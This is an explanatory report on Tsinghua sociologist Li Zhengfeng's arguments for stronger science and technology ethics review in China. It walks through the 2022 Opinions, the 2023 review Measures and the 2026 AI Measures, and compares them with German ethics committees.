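# Li Zhengfeng on how China should organize science and technology ethics review

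## Who is Li Zhengfeng, and why does he want stronger ethics review in China?

Li Zhengfeng (李正风) is a professor of sociology at Tsinghua University in Beijing who studies science policy and the ethics of science and technology. China's leadership made research ethics a matter of national policy in 2022. Li has since explained and defended that policy in an interview and in journal articles. He wants the committees that check research for ethical risk to improve, mainly because China's science grew quickly and, as he sees it, its ethical controls came late.

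Tsinghua University lists Li as director of a research center on science and society and deputy director of its Center for Science and Technology Development and Governance. He is also associate editor-in-chief of two journals, *Studies in Science of Science* and *Cultures of Science*. For the government, he served in the group that drafted the national science and technology program for 2006 to 2020 and in the expert group on revising the Science and Technology Progress Law, the country's basic statute on research. Legislators added a clause on ethics governance to that law in December 2021, but Tsinghua's profile of Li does not give the year of the revision he worked on or link him to the clause.

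### What an ethics committee can stop

An ethics committee is a group inside a university, research institute, hospital or company that examines research for ethical risk, normally before the work starts. In *Without ethics, will technology backfire on humanity?*, an interview with the state news agency China News Service, Li says a project cannot simply go ahead if the researchers have not thought the ethical issues through, or if the committee finds the risk excessive and withholds approval.

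The main policy text behind this power is the 2022 Opinions, which the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued together. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published an English translation, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). Under the Opinions, research on humans or laboratory animals needs a committee's approval. Organizations that do ethically sensitive work in fields such as the life sciences, medicine and AI must have their own committee, and an organization that cannot form one must commission another organization's. Project leaders must stay within the scope the committee approved.

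A committee's main power is therefore to refuse approval. Punishment is left to an employer, a funder or the responsible ministry, which can take back money, revoke honors, order a researcher to stop, or bar the person from government-funded work for a time.

### Two meanings of "science and technology ethics"

Committees deal with only part of what Li means by science and technology ethics (科技伦理). *中国式现代化视域下科技伦理治理的问题意识* (Wang, Wen and Li, 2024), an article on the ethical problems of China's modernization, separates a narrow sense of the term from a broad one. Li wrote it with Wang Shuo, a doctoral student at Tsinghua, and Wen Kanxiao of Peking University. In the narrow sense, the term means research ethics, the professional values and rules of conduct that people follow when they do research or develop technology. The 2022 Opinions use it this way. In the broad sense, it means the social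 ethics of an age shaped by technology, and it covers everything from the first experiment to the everyday use of a product. On this view, anyone in society can cause an ethical problem, and anyone may have a part in governing it. The article mostly uses the broad sense.

They do not discuss how that choice matters for committees. Their examples include an algorithm that records delivery riders' working minutes, machines that take over low-skilled jobs, and the gap in digital skills between cities and the countryside. A committee that reads one proposal at a time can do little about most of this. It could ask the designers of a dispatch algorithm how they plan to protect riders, but it cannot judge how many jobs an economy will lose, because no single project decides that. Some of Li's case for stronger ethics governance therefore rests on harms that better committees would do little to reduce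 and that call for labor law, education or regulation instead.

Wang, one of Li's co-authors, observes in *科技伦理研究的身份困境分析*, a later article written without Li, that the term now extends beyond research ethics and that its core concept has become more and more blurred as its usage has widened.

### How ethics review became national policy

China's leadership created the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission in 2019. China revised its Science and Technology Progress Law in December 2021, and the official news agency Xinhua published the Opinions on March 20, 2022. According to Science and Technology Daily (2022), Xiang Libin, a vice-minister of science and technology, called them the country's first comprehensive guideline on the subject.

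The Opinions assigned the national commission to guide and coordinate the whole system and to draw up a list of high-risk research. The Ministry of Science and Technology ran its secretariat. In March 2023, a reform of Party and state institutions placed the commission under the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body. According to Wang and colleagues, the reform plan describes the ethics commission as an academic and professional committee of experts, which sounds like an advisory role. Committees inside institutions still review individual projects.

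Ten ministries issued the detailed procedure, the 2023 Measures, in September 2023 (Zhou, Sun and Zhou, 2024, *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*). The national learned society that the Opinions had called for was not founded until November 27, 2026, at Fudan University in Shanghai. Wen and Fan (2026), in *新华鲜报丨推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立*, report that the society will work on ethical norms and standards, professional advice and training.

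### The latecomer argument

Li made his case to a general audience in the China News Service interview. Tsinghua's transcript is undated, but the interviewer refers to the Opinions as already issued, so the interview took place after March 20, 2022.

Li argues that when Britain became a scientific power in the 16th and 17th centuries, and Germany in the 19th, researchers were more likely to study mechanical motion or the inorganic world. Today's life sciences and information technology involve far more research on human beings, so ethical questions come up at almost every step. China declared in 2016 that it meant to become a world power in science and technology, and Li thinks it cannot do that now without taking responsibility for the ethics.

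Li says Europe and America faced these questions earlier because modern science was institutionalized there first and the warnings came sooner. He dates the first science and technology ethics committees to the 1960s and describes the Western system as mature and built from the bottom up. China started late, but its research advanced fast enough to face the problems of frontier science directly. He argues that China must therefore build in a short time what others developed over a long one, which requires stronger measures, a plan for the whole system, and repairs where it is weakest. He thinks China can't just copy another country's system, because the right form of governance depends on a country's cultural traditions, its institutions and what its society will tolerate.

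He cites no sources for any of these steps in the interview, which is normal for the format. Some of them have support elsewhere.

Li's point about modern science is the best supported. In the commentary *科技伦理治理要准确把握新科技革命及其伦理问题的新特点* (2024), he and his Tsinghua colleague Liu Yaoyao argue that ethical problems now arise earlier, in basic research and the first stages of development. Their examples are gene editing and synthetic biology, where responsibility is already a concern in basic research, and AI systems built on neural networks, which may be too opaque and unpredictable for older tests that assume fixed behavior. If they are right, there is good reason for committees to review work before it begins, as they do. But Li and Liu argue from examples and do not count how many projects raise such problems, so "almost every step" is still an impression.

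Li's history is shakier, because it draws too sharp a contrast between a Western system that grew up by itself and a Chinese one that the state has to plan. The broad pattern is not absurd, but the US government also shaped ethics review. The Public Health Service made committee review a condition of its research grants in 1966, and Congress wrote a review requirement into law in 1974. Local committees did the reviewing, but the federal government had told institutions to have them.

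China's own government says that its controls lagged. The Opinions list imperfect institutions, incomplete systems and uneven development across fields. Two years later, Wang and colleagues repeat this diagnosis in almost the same words and add no data on ethics review, so the two texts count as one piece of evidence. The admission is still significant because it comes from the Party and government offices responsible for the policy.

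On the claim that governance must fit the country, Li and Liu mention national differences in limits on the use of data, and resistance in Muslim countries to in vitro fertilization and stem-cell therapy. These cases show that societies disagree about which research is acceptable, but not that each society needs a differently organized committee. A committee built on a German or American plan could still apply Chinese norms. Li himself, writing with Wang and Wen, recommends learning from developed countries' ethical norms, legal systems and review practice, and they single out the European Union's AI Act as worth studying.

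Li also says in the interview that governance needs a sense of shared responsibility, and that people's growing awareness of ethics gives a realistic basis for consensus. His example is facial recognition and privacy. The later article makes this look optimistic. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which 81.52 percent of Chinese respondents accepted the "Skynet" network of facial-recognition cameras, while facial recognition was also one of the two technologies that the public viewed most negatively. A Tsinghua survey of December 2023, with 3,000 valid responses from an online quota sample, found that acceptance varied widely with the use. Some respondents put privacy first and others public safety. The sample was not random, so the percentages may not hold for the whole population, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain the split. A committee reviewing a facial-recognition project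 therefore has no consensus to apply, and has to take a side or find terms that both sides can accept.

### Ethics dumping

Li's other argument for stronger review concerns ethics dumping. He told China News Service that this happens when research that would be hard to carry out under a developed system of ethical governance moves to a country with weak norms. Wang and colleagues define it a little more widely, as research done abroad that the researchers' own country forbids, or that it might allow but that would probably cause controversy. Their cases include genome research on the San people of southern Africa, cervical cancer screening studies in India, and a study that used blood samples from villagers in the Chinese province of Anhui.

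They also list the work of He Jiankui, the scientist who announced in 2018 that gene-edited babies had been born in China. This case fits their definition badly because He Jiankui was a Chinese researcher working in China. It is better evidence of weak control at home than of foreigners exporting forbidden research, but it still supports Li's demand for stronger review.

The numbers in the article are weaker evidence than the cases. Wang and colleagues write that large clinical trials are gradually moving from rich countries to poorer ones, and they cite ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of trials. On March 6, 2024, it listed 65,991 studies, of which 31 percent were located only in the United States and 64 percent only outside it. The second group includes Germany and Japan as well as poor countries, and a count from a single day cannot show a change over time. They also cite a Mexican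 survey in which 43.48 percent of respondents thought ethics dumping was common, but this measures opinion rather than how often it happens.

Li's argument doesn't depend on a trend, though. If one country bars an experiment and another barely checks, a researcher determined to do it has a reason to go to the second country, where a competent ethics committee may be the last obstacle. To address this, the Opinions require an international project to pass ethics review in every partner's country. If the risk is high, Chinese authorities must also have experts examine the result of the review.

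Li's tone on the subject varies between texts. In the interview he asks for international standards and conventions, trust between countries, and an end to "parochial national protectionism and nationalism." In the 2024 article he and his co-authors also call for global cooperation, but they link ethics dumping to China's scientific self-reliance and warn that foreign forces could exploit gaps in Chinese regulation. Both positions lead to closer review of international projects, but they could lead to different views on how far a Chinese committee should trust a foreign partner's approval.

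### Does review steer research or slow it down?

Li ends the interview by saying that ethics governance is meant to steer research in a legitimate direction and clear obstacles from its path, not to hinder it. He offers no evidence for this, and it is slightly at odds with his own account of committees, which can hold a project back, since steering research has to include stopping some of it. The claim makes more sense for research as a whole than for any one project, and Wang and colleagues give a reason for it: serious ethical violations harm the country's development, so preventing them helps science even as it restrains it.

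Whether review has that effect depends on factors Li does not estimate, such as how long approval takes and how many harmful projects review prevents. A committee that delayed a low-risk study for a year would hinder it, whatever the system's purpose.

Other Chinese scholars hold the same view. Liu Junrong, an ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, says in Zhang (2026), in *AI与伦理*, that ethics should be a "navigator" for technology and not its "brake." Liu was speaking about medical AI, not responding to Li. The Opinions had already called for China to promote innovation and prevent risk together, so the agreement mostly shows how widely people in the field share the official view.

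Li has a stronger case when he tells China News Service that ethical norms are "no longer entirely soft constraints," because administrative controls and law now back them. The sanctions in the Opinions support this, at least on paper, since a researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding, honors and professional certification.

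## How does ethics review work under China's rules of 2023 and 2026?

Two sets of rules govern the committees that Li wants to strengthen. The 2023 Measures set out the review procedure step by step for every field of research, and the 2026 AI Measures adapt it to artificial intelligence. Searches in Chinese found no comment by Li on either set of rules or on expert re-examination, the extra check that both require for the riskiest projects. The 2024 commentary by Li and Liu, published after the 2023 Measures took effect, calls for greater review capacity but doesn't mention them.

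Ten bodies adopted the 2023 Measures on September 7, 2023. The ten include the ministries for science, education and industry, the health commission and the Central Military Commission's science and technology committee. The science ministry published the Measures on October 8, and they took effect on December 1.

### Which research needs review, and who reviews it

The 2022 Opinions already required approval for research on people or laboratory animals. The 2023 Measures make clear that research on people includes surveys, observation and work that uses human biological samples or personal data. Their main change is to also require review of work that involves neither people nor animals but could create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the existing rules for medicine cover only life science and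 medical research involving people, while a team that trains a model on public text may now need approval because the model could harm public order.

Each committee writes a method for assessing ethical risk, and research teams use it to find out whether they need to apply for review. Zhou and colleagues doubt that this will be easy, because few methods exist for measuring such risks. The closest model they offer is a drug regulator's guideline on weighing the benefits and risks of new medicines, which won't help much in assessing algorithms.

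The Measures keep the Opinions' rule that institutions doing ethically sensitive work must have their own committee, and they let other institutions set one up if they need it. The Measures do not define "sensitive," so an AI company has some room to conclude that its work is not sensitive.

A committee needs at least seven members, with one chair and several deputy chairs. It must include scientists from the relevant fields, experts in subjects such as ethics and law, both men and women, and people from outside the institution. The Measures set no minimum number of outsiders, so a university could probably satisfy the rule with one or two. In ethnic autonomous areas, the committee also needs members who know local conditions. Members serve terms of up to five years and can be reappointed any number of times.

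Institutions that have no ethics committee must still commission another institution's committee. The same duty applies to institutions whose committee is not up to the task and to researchers who have no employer. (CSET's English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), garbles this point, so it reads like a rule about institutions without research staff.) Zhou and colleagues welcome the change, since independent researchers previously had to attach themselves to an institution. They also say nobody has yet worked out how a committee should check the quality of a project run by someone it does not employ.

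### From application to decision

The project leader submits the research plan, a description of the likely ethical risks and the measures to control them, the sources of funding, and a declaration of conflicts of interest. The application also includes consent forms, documents on the origin of samples, data or animals, and a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. If anything is missing, the committee must tell the applicant about all the gaps together.

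The committee normally reviews a project at a meeting, which at least five members must attend, including some from each category of member. It can call in the applicant to explain the plan and invite outside experts, who do not vote. The committee considers whether the work has scientific and social value and whether the benefits justify the risks. It then applies criteria specific to the type of research. For human studies, it looks at recruitment, consent, privacy and compensation for injury. For animal studies, it looks at whether researchers could replace the animals, use fewer of them or treat them better. For data and algorithms, it looks at fairness, transparency, reliability and control.

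The committee can approve the project, approve it with changes, ask to see it again after changes, or reject it with reasons. It generally must decide within 30 calendar days of accepting the application, though it can extend this in special cases if it names a new deadline.

Under the 2023 Measures, each decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present. The medical research rules instead require more than half of the whole committee, according to Zhou and colleagues. On a committee of seven, the medical rule always needs four votes, while the 2023 Measures need four if five or six members attend and five if all seven do. On a committee of fifteen, the medical rule needs eight, while the 2023 Measures need only four if five members attend. Zhou and colleagues think the change suits new and small institutions outside medicine. That seems right, but it also lets about a quarter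 of a large committee approve a project.

An applicant who disagrees can appeal in writing, but only to the committee that made the decision.

The chair may assign a project to two or more members instead of a full meeting if its risks are no greater than those of daily life or a health check-up. This simplified procedure also covers small changes to an approved plan and follow-up reviews of projects that have not changed much. The members who handle such a case can approve it but cannot reject it. If they reach a negative finding, have doubts or disagree, or if one member requests it, the case goes to a full meeting. A mistaken approval is therefore less likely to be caught than a mistaken rejection.

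In a public emergency, the committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours. Someone with expertise in the field has to take part, as a member or an invited adviser. An emergency does not justify skipping the review or lowering its standards.

The committee must generally review each approved project at least every 12 months, and it can suspend or stop a project. Project leaders must report changes that could alter the ethical risk, and the committee may then start a new review.

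### Expert re-examination

For a short list of activities, a committee's approval is only preliminary. An outside panel then checks it. The science ministry publishes the list and can change it. The first version, annexed to the 2023 Measures, has seven entries:

- creating new species that could have a major effect on human life and health, on values or on the environment;
- putting human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and letting them develop into individuals in an animal's womb;
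- basic research that changes the genetic material or heredity of human germ cells, fertilized eggs or embryos before implantation;
- clinical research on invasive brain-computer interfaces for neurological and mental illness;
- developing systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behavior, emotions or health;
- developing algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilize public opinion or guide social consciousness;
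- developing highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

The biological entries on the list are fairly precise, so a laboratory can tell whether they cover its work, such as editing embryos. The entry on public opinion is much looser. It doesn't specify a number of users, a model size or a purpose, so it might cover a general chatbot as easily as a tool for political campaigns. The institution's own committee decides whether the list covers a project.

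If a project needs expert re-examination, the institution applies to the provincial authority or to the national ministry in charge of the field. That body convenes a panel of at least five experts, which must include leading scientists in the field and specialists in subjects such as ethics and law. Panel members may not re-examine a project that their own committee reviewed, and they must declare any direct interest in the matter.

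The panel receives the whole application and the committee's preliminary opinion. It mainly judges whether the opinion complies with law and ethical requirements, and whether the committee assessed the risks and safeguards fully and reasonably. In doing so, it must consider the needs of technological development and the actual state of Chinese science, so the standard already gives some weight to progress. The panel can also examine other matters it thinks necessary, and it can question the committee and the researchers.

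The panel can only agree or disagree, and either decision needs the support of two-thirds of all its experts. The authority generally has to reply within 30 days of receiving the application. Formally, the institution's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. But the Measures also make it a violation to start a listed activity that has not passed re-examination, so in practice the panel's disagreement should work as a veto.

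Listed projects also face stricter follow-up. The committee must generally review them at least every six months, and a major change in risk requires a new review and a new panel. A project may skip the panel only if the state already requires official approval for the activity and makes ethical compliance a condition of that approval.

Zhou and colleagues call re-examination the soul of the system for high-risk research, but their main worry is that some high-risk projects won't be identified. They think it unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to report their own projects, since some deliberately avoid review and others are poorly managed. If a committee wrongly leaves a project off the list, a panel has no way to catch it. Zhou and colleagues also expect standards to differ between panels, and they would rather not rely on experts' self-discipline to maintain secrecy and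 avoid conflicts of interest when the research promises large rewards. They compare the Chinese panels with bodies in the European Union, Britain and the United States, which review high-risk research directly and use the result in funding decisions.

They would also give panels more options, such as conditional agreement or agreement after changes. This would be an improvement, because a panel that finds one weak safeguard in a good project currently has to reject the opinion or let the weakness pass.

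Provinces have to find the experts. Sichuan asked institutions to nominate people with a senior title or a doctorate, a clean integrity record and good knowledge of the rules, and gave preference to those with experience or training in ethics review. Zhou and colleagues report similar work in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu.

### Independence and accountability

An institution must provide its committee with staff, office space and money, and must take "effective measures" to ensure that the committee works independently. The Measures do not specify what these are. Interfering with a review is a violation, but there is no specific rule against pressure from a university president, for example. Committees must have a system for managing conflicts of interest, and members must step aside when the conflict rules require it.

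The state monitors ethics review mainly through a national registration platform. An institution must register its committee within 30 days of setting it up, and each listed project within 30 days of approval. By March 31 each year, it must report on the committee's work and its listed projects from the previous year. Ordinary projects do not need to be registered individually. Committees must make their review system and procedures public, but no article requires them to publish their decisions, so outsiders would find it hard to compare how strict different committees are.

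Anyone can complain to the institution or to the authorities. The Measures list violations by researchers, such as forging an approval, starting without one or going beyond its scope. They also list violations by committee members, such as falsifying material, favoritism and neglect of duty. The Measures set no fines of their own. The authorities punish offenders under other laws, and offenders can also face civil or criminal liability.

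The institution has the first duty to investigate suspected violations. If the institution or its head is the suspect, the department that oversees it investigates instead, or the provincial science department if no department does. For government-funded projects, the department that manages the project organizes the inquiry. This division of work is reasonable, but it lets a university that wants to protect a star researcher investigate first.

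### What the 2026 AI Measures changed

Ten bodies adopted the 2026 AI Measures on March 20, 2026, with immediate effect. The public saw them about two weeks later. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives April 2 as the date of issue in *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) followed on April 3. The issuers this time included the cyberspace regulator, the central bank and the state planning commission, but not the military committee.

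The industry ministry now leads on AI ethics, while the science ministry still coordinates the whole system. In its explanation of the AI rules, the industry ministry describes the 2023 Measures as the general law of ethics review and the new rules as a refinement for AI. The 2023 Measures still govern anything the AI rules leave out, such as the two-thirds vote.

Service centers are the main new feature. Provincial authorities and national ministries can set them up within existing institutions to offer review, re-examination, training and advice. Centers need full-time staff who are competent in AI ethics. An institution without a capable committee takes its AI projects to a center, and researchers with no employer must do the same. The authorities can also let a center re-examine a project, but not if the same center did the first review. This rule is necessary to keep centers from checking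 their own work.

The questions for AI projects are more specific than in 2023. A committee has to consider how the team selected its training data, whether the system could discriminate, and whether it can cope with extreme conditions. It also looks at whether users can intervene, whether the developers explain how the system works and what could go wrong, whether logs make each stage traceable, and how the team protects private data. The list includes protection against "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨), so a committee now has an explicit reason to ask about the delivery riders in the article that Li wrote with Wang and Wen.

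The AI rules drop the option of approving a project with changes. A committee can approve a project, require changes and review it again, or reject it. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) lists "approval after modification" as the middle option, but the Chinese text and the ministry's explanation both require another review. Appeals now have deadlines of three working days for filing and seven working days for a new decision if the grounds are good.

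The 2026 list of AI activities that need expert re-examination repeats the three AI-related entries from 2023, on human-machine systems, public opinion and autonomous decisions. The 2026 text also settles who convenes the expert panel. Central state-owned companies, and universities, institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies, apply to the ministry concerned, and everyone else applies to the province. In emergencies, the review before re-examination should generally take no more than 36 hours.

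The exemption from re-examination has changed more than the list. Besides formal approval, official registration or filing can now replace re-examination if ethical compliance is part of the requirement. The text names three areas: deep synthesis (AI-made or altered media), recommendation algorithms and generative AI services. The ministry says this reduces the burden on companies, and it does avoid checking the same thing twice. But many of the systems best able to sway public opinion are in these areas. The protection that remains depends on how seriously officials consider ethics when they handle a filing, and the AI Measures set no standard for that.

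The AI Measures also have no penalties of their own, as SESEC notes. Violations fall under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress.

On May 9, 2026, the industry ministry announced a pilot program to test the system. It covers the provinces and province-level cities that already host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) reports that companies and research institutions there must carry out ethics reviews.

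SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) describes a program that was to run from June 1 to November 30, 2026, with one or two cities from each province. Its planned products include more than five standards and a database of ethical risk cases. Provincial authorities had to hold at least three expert reviews and use what they learned to help update the high-risk list. Three cases can show whether the paperwork and deadlines are workable, but they are too few to show whether panels in different provinces would judge the same project alike, one of the worries Zhou and colleagues raised.

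### An example: a model that could sway public opinion

Suppose a university team wants to build a language model that writes personal messages about vaccination, and to test how much the messages change volunteers' minds. The project involves people and personal data, which is enough to require ethics review. The committee also decides that the model belongs on the high-risk list because it is meant to shift opinions.

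The team describes the algorithm, the source of its data, its tests and the people who might use the finished model. It adds a risk assessment and a plan for emergencies, such as someone copying the model to spread false claims. The committee accepts the application for review on March 1 and has until March 31 to decide. Five of its members meet, and four vote in favor. If the committee had rejected the application, the team would have had three working days to appeal.

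The university then applies for expert re-examination, either to the central ministry it is directly under or, if there is none, to the province. The exemption probably doesn't apply, because the team is running an experiment and not offering a public service that it would have to file with a regulator. If the authority receives the papers on April 5, the panel's answer is due by May 5. At least four of five experts must agree for the project to go ahead.

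The committee gives its final approval on May 10. The rules set no deadline for this step or for sending the papers to the panel, so a slow university could add weeks to the 60 days that the two reviews may take. The university registers the project by June 9, and the committee does its first follow-up review by November 10. If the team decides before then to release the model to the public, it has to tell the committee. A release could change the risk enough to require a new review and a new panel.

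## How does Li think ethics committees should be built?

Li wants ethics committees to have members from many disciplines, balanced between the sciences and the humanities, and to keep adjusting as new risks appear. He has published little detail on either idea. The membership proposal takes up one sentence of his 2024 commentary with Liu Yaoyao, after a longer argument about how the ethical problems of new technology differ from older ones.

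### Six features of new ethical problems

Li and Liu argue that earlier technological revolutions came from progress in a single field, while digital technology, AI and the life sciences are now changing society together. They list six features of the resulting ethical problems and propose remedies for five of them.

| Feature | What Li and Liu mean | Remedy they attach to it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier onset | Problems arise in basic research and early development | None by name |
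| Wide spread | Problems reach individuals, organizations, countries and humanity as a whole, and cross the lines between industries | Ethics education for students and the public |
| Deep disruption | Technology changes the human body and unsettles the basis of morality and institutions | Agile and preventive governance |
| Uncertainty | Nobody can foresee the form, range or severity of a problem, and existing ethical frameworks may not fit it | Agile and preventive governance |
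| Specialization | Risks differ greatly between technical fields, and judging them takes expert knowledge | Cross-disciplinary review groups |
| Dependence on setting | One technology raises different problems in different cultures and uses | Cross-disciplinary review groups |

Li and Liu also want more support for research on ethics, which they link to the new problems in general. Oddly, they offer no specific remedy for earlier onset. They don't link it to preventive governance, which is the obvious match.

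Some of the features are more useful to a committee than others. To illustrate uncertainty, Li and Liu cite Francis Fukuyama's worry that a posthuman world may have lost its shared humanity, and Yuval Noah Harari's prediction of biological castes. Such forecasts don't help a committee much when it has to judge one cell study. Specialization and dependence on setting are closer to its daily work, and the proposal on membership is based on these two features.

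### Cross-disciplinary review groups

Li and Liu think whoever sets up an ethics committee should aim for a cross-disciplinary review group that balances experts from the sciences and the humanities. The group would help draw up universal principles for ethical rules in China and the world. Li and Liu don't specify the group's size or the ratio of science to humanities experts, and they don't say whether the group is the whole committee or part of it.

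The argument from the features to the group is incomplete, because specialization alone would favor a committee of specialists. It probably also assumes that no single discipline can make the whole judgment. An engineer can estimate how a brain implant might fail, but a lawyer or ethicist may be better at judging whether a patient's consent to that risk is meaningful. Dependence on setting gives weaker support, because nurses, patients or local residents may know a setting best, and a philosophy professor may know it no better than the engineer.

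The 2023 Measures already required committees to have mixed membership when the commentary appeared. Li and Liu add that the mix should be balanced. A committee of five engineers, one ethicist and one lawyer, for example, could satisfy the Measures but would hardly be balanced.

Huang (2024), of Fudan University, argues in *The History and Functions of Science and Technology Ethics Committees* that committees rarely need theoretical debate, because their aim is a judgment that people with different views can accept. If so, the humanities members are needed less for philosophy than for running a fair discussion and noticing whose interests are missing from it.

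The "universal principles" are harder to defend. Li and Liu write that limited information and bounded rationality make precise, uniform principles hard to achieve, and that ethical problems have the character of "local knowledge." The two positions are compatible only if the universal principles are few and general and each committee works out what they mean for its own cases. Wang Shuo and colleagues, writing with Li, do believe that nations and religions share some basic values. Their example is UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which 24 experts drafted and 193 member states negotiated for more than 100 hours.

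That example also suggests that a different body should draft principles. Chen Lei, a deputy dean of Sichuan University's West China School of Clinical Medicine, says in Guangming Online's *守卫伦理底线 护航医学创新* (2026) that experts writing guidelines on brain-computer interfaces and gene therapy often needed dozens of discussions to agree. A hospital committee with 30 days to decide on a project doesn't have time for that. A national group could write the principles and local committees could apply them. Li and Liu don't propose this division of labor, but it would make their idea more workable.

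### Does one mixed committee know enough about each field?

Germany, by contrast, mostly has separate committees for different kinds of research. Wang Fei of Dalian University of Technology describes the German system in *德国科技伦理审查委员会的体系架构、工作机制及经验分析* (2023) and recommends that China learn from it. Wang was not responding to Li and finished the article before China issued the 2023 Measures.

Germany's oldest ethics committees are medical. The first dates from 1973, and there are now 54, which together receive nearly 10,000 applications a year. Separate bodies oversee animal experiments, and another 33 committees specialize in psychology. Social science has 49 committees, but review there is mostly voluntary and relies heavily on researchers assessing their own projects.

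According to Wang Fei, many Chinese universities with medical programs have only one general research ethics committee, and some of these committees also investigate research misconduct. Wang Fei argues that having so many tasks makes a committee less professional and its judgments less precise. This is a serious objection to a single mixed committee. A medical committee that reviews 185 applications a year learns to recognize a badly designed trial. A general committee may review a brain implant once and a recommendation algorithm a week later, with only one member who understands each.

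The German evidence is suggestive at best. Wang Fei credits the committees' organization for fast, high-quality review, but also mentions Germany's rigorous scientific tradition, and does not compare the mistakes or delays of specialized and general committees. Germany's committees aren't all specialized, either. More than 120 institutions have committees for security-relevant research, meaning work that others could misuse. These committees cover almost every discipline, though they mostly give advice and conduct few reviews. The German Data Forum, an advisory council on social and economic data, has also called for a multidisciplinary national committee to review projects that span several fields, which Li could cite in his favor.

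Li and Wang Fei also disagree less than they seem to, because Li and Liu are concerned with who sits on a committee, and Wang Fei with which projects it handles. German medical committees judge a study's scientific quality, ethical justification and legality, so even a specialized committee needs more than one kind of expertise. A Chinese university could have separate medical and AI committees, each with scientists, lawyers and ethicists.

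The conflict affects small institutions that can't fill two committees. They could follow the German Data Forum's advice for social science, which is to check before founding a local committee whether they expect enough applications and have enough qualified reviewers. Liu Junrong, the ethicist who called ethics a "navigator," suggests a cheaper solution in his interview with Zhang. He says members cannot know every field, so a committee without the right expert should at least hire an independent adviser. This would fill many gaps, but outside experts have no vote under the Chinese rules, and members who don't understand the technology would still have to decide how far to trust the adviser.

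Germany's joint organizations may be the easier part to copy. The association of medical committees, founded in 1983, has 13 working groups, supplies model documents and trains committee members at least twice a year. It also has an ombudsman for applicants who feel a committee treated them unfairly. Member committees recognize each other's decisions. For drug trials at several sites, local committees check the researchers and facilities and report to a lead committee, which reviews the application. Wang Fei says Chinese medical committees have no regular channel like this and largely work in isolation.

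China's new national ethics society could take on some of this work. In Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026), the society's first president, Mei Hong, calls it a bridge between the natural sciences, engineering, the humanities and the social sciences. This is close to what Li wants inside committees. But Mei describes a learned society, not a federation of committees, and he doesn't mention mutual recognition or a channel for applicants' complaints.

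### Agile and preventive governance

In the commentary's English summary, Li and Liu define agile governance as a flexible approach that adapts quickly to changing circumstances. Preventive governance means anticipating ethical problems and stopping them before they arise. The 2022 Opinions, an official policy document, had already paired the two, calling for prevention throughout a project and for "agile governance," with early warning and tracking of risks.

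Li and Liu name two methods, "value-sensitive design" and dynamic risk assessment, but they don't set out committee procedures for them. Any conclusion about how a committee should apply them is therefore inference.

Value-sensitive design would mean discussing ethical values before a project starts, while researchers can still easily change the design. A committee that first sees a finished plan comes late to this discussion. Wang Fei shows that committees can be involved earlier. German researchers often revise animal experiments several times on the committee's advice, and first drafts seldom pass. However, a committee may be less critical of a design it helped to shape.

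Under dynamic assessment, the committee would have to reconsider its approval whenever important evidence arrives during a project. The Chinese rules partly provide for this through follow-up reviews. In ScienceNet's *6岁女童死于基因治疗* (2026), Qi Zhi describes what can go wrong. A Shanghai hospital's committee approved an experimental gene-editing treatment in January 2025, before the animal toxicity report was ready. In February the report showed moderate to severe liver damage in all four macaques that had received the same kind of delivery. Doctors treated a six-year-old girl in March, and she died a week later. Qi questions whether the committee had any system for following up on such a warning.

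After a project, a committee could compare the harms it expected with those that occurred, then revise how it assesses risk. Ma Jie, of Suzhou University of Science and Technology, offers a way to think about this in *科技伦理审查的适应性机制研究*, using the philosophical idea of reflective equilibrium. In reflective equilibrium, people adjust their judgments about cases, their principles and their background theories until these fit together. When a principle conflicts with its judgment of a hard case, a committee using this approach could revise either one.

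Agile governance works best when harm shows early and people can undo it. Li and Liu warn that altering the human body may have irreversible consequences, and in such cases a quick correction comes too late. Committees must then rely mainly on prevention, yet Li and Liu also say that nobody can reliably predict the outcome. A committee facing an irreversible experiment needs to know how much uncertainty it may accept, and combining agile and preventive governance doesn't set that limit. Frequent rule changes would also be hard on researchers, who need to know that an approved project won't become unacceptable halfway through without new evidence.

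### Committees as boundary organizations

Li comes closest to discussing the internal design of ethics committees at the end of his article with Wang Shuo and Wen Kanxiao. They call the ethics committee a "boundary organization," a term from science policy studies for a body that works between two sides and is accountable to both, in this case science and public authority. They ask what structure, division of duties and workflow would make such a committee most effective, but leave the question for future research.

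It isn't certain which committee they mean. The question comes shortly after a sentence on the national ethics commission, but the wording could also cover committees inside institutions. A national commission advises the leadership, so it has to translate between experts and officials. A university committee decides on projects by the university's own staff and depends on the university for money and office space. It therefore has to deal with the university as a third party, which a simple division between science and government leaves out.

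The idea still has some practical consequences that the authors don't draw. If a committee must answer to both sides, scientists need to trust its technical judgment and the authorities need to be able to check that it followed the rules. That favors written reasons for decisions and a clear line between giving advice and granting approval. In the same list of questions, Wang Shuo and colleagues ask how to strengthen the Party's overall leadership of ethics governance. This could give committees more authority over powerful researchers, but if officials decided the outcome of individual reviews, the committee would no longer stand between the two sides.

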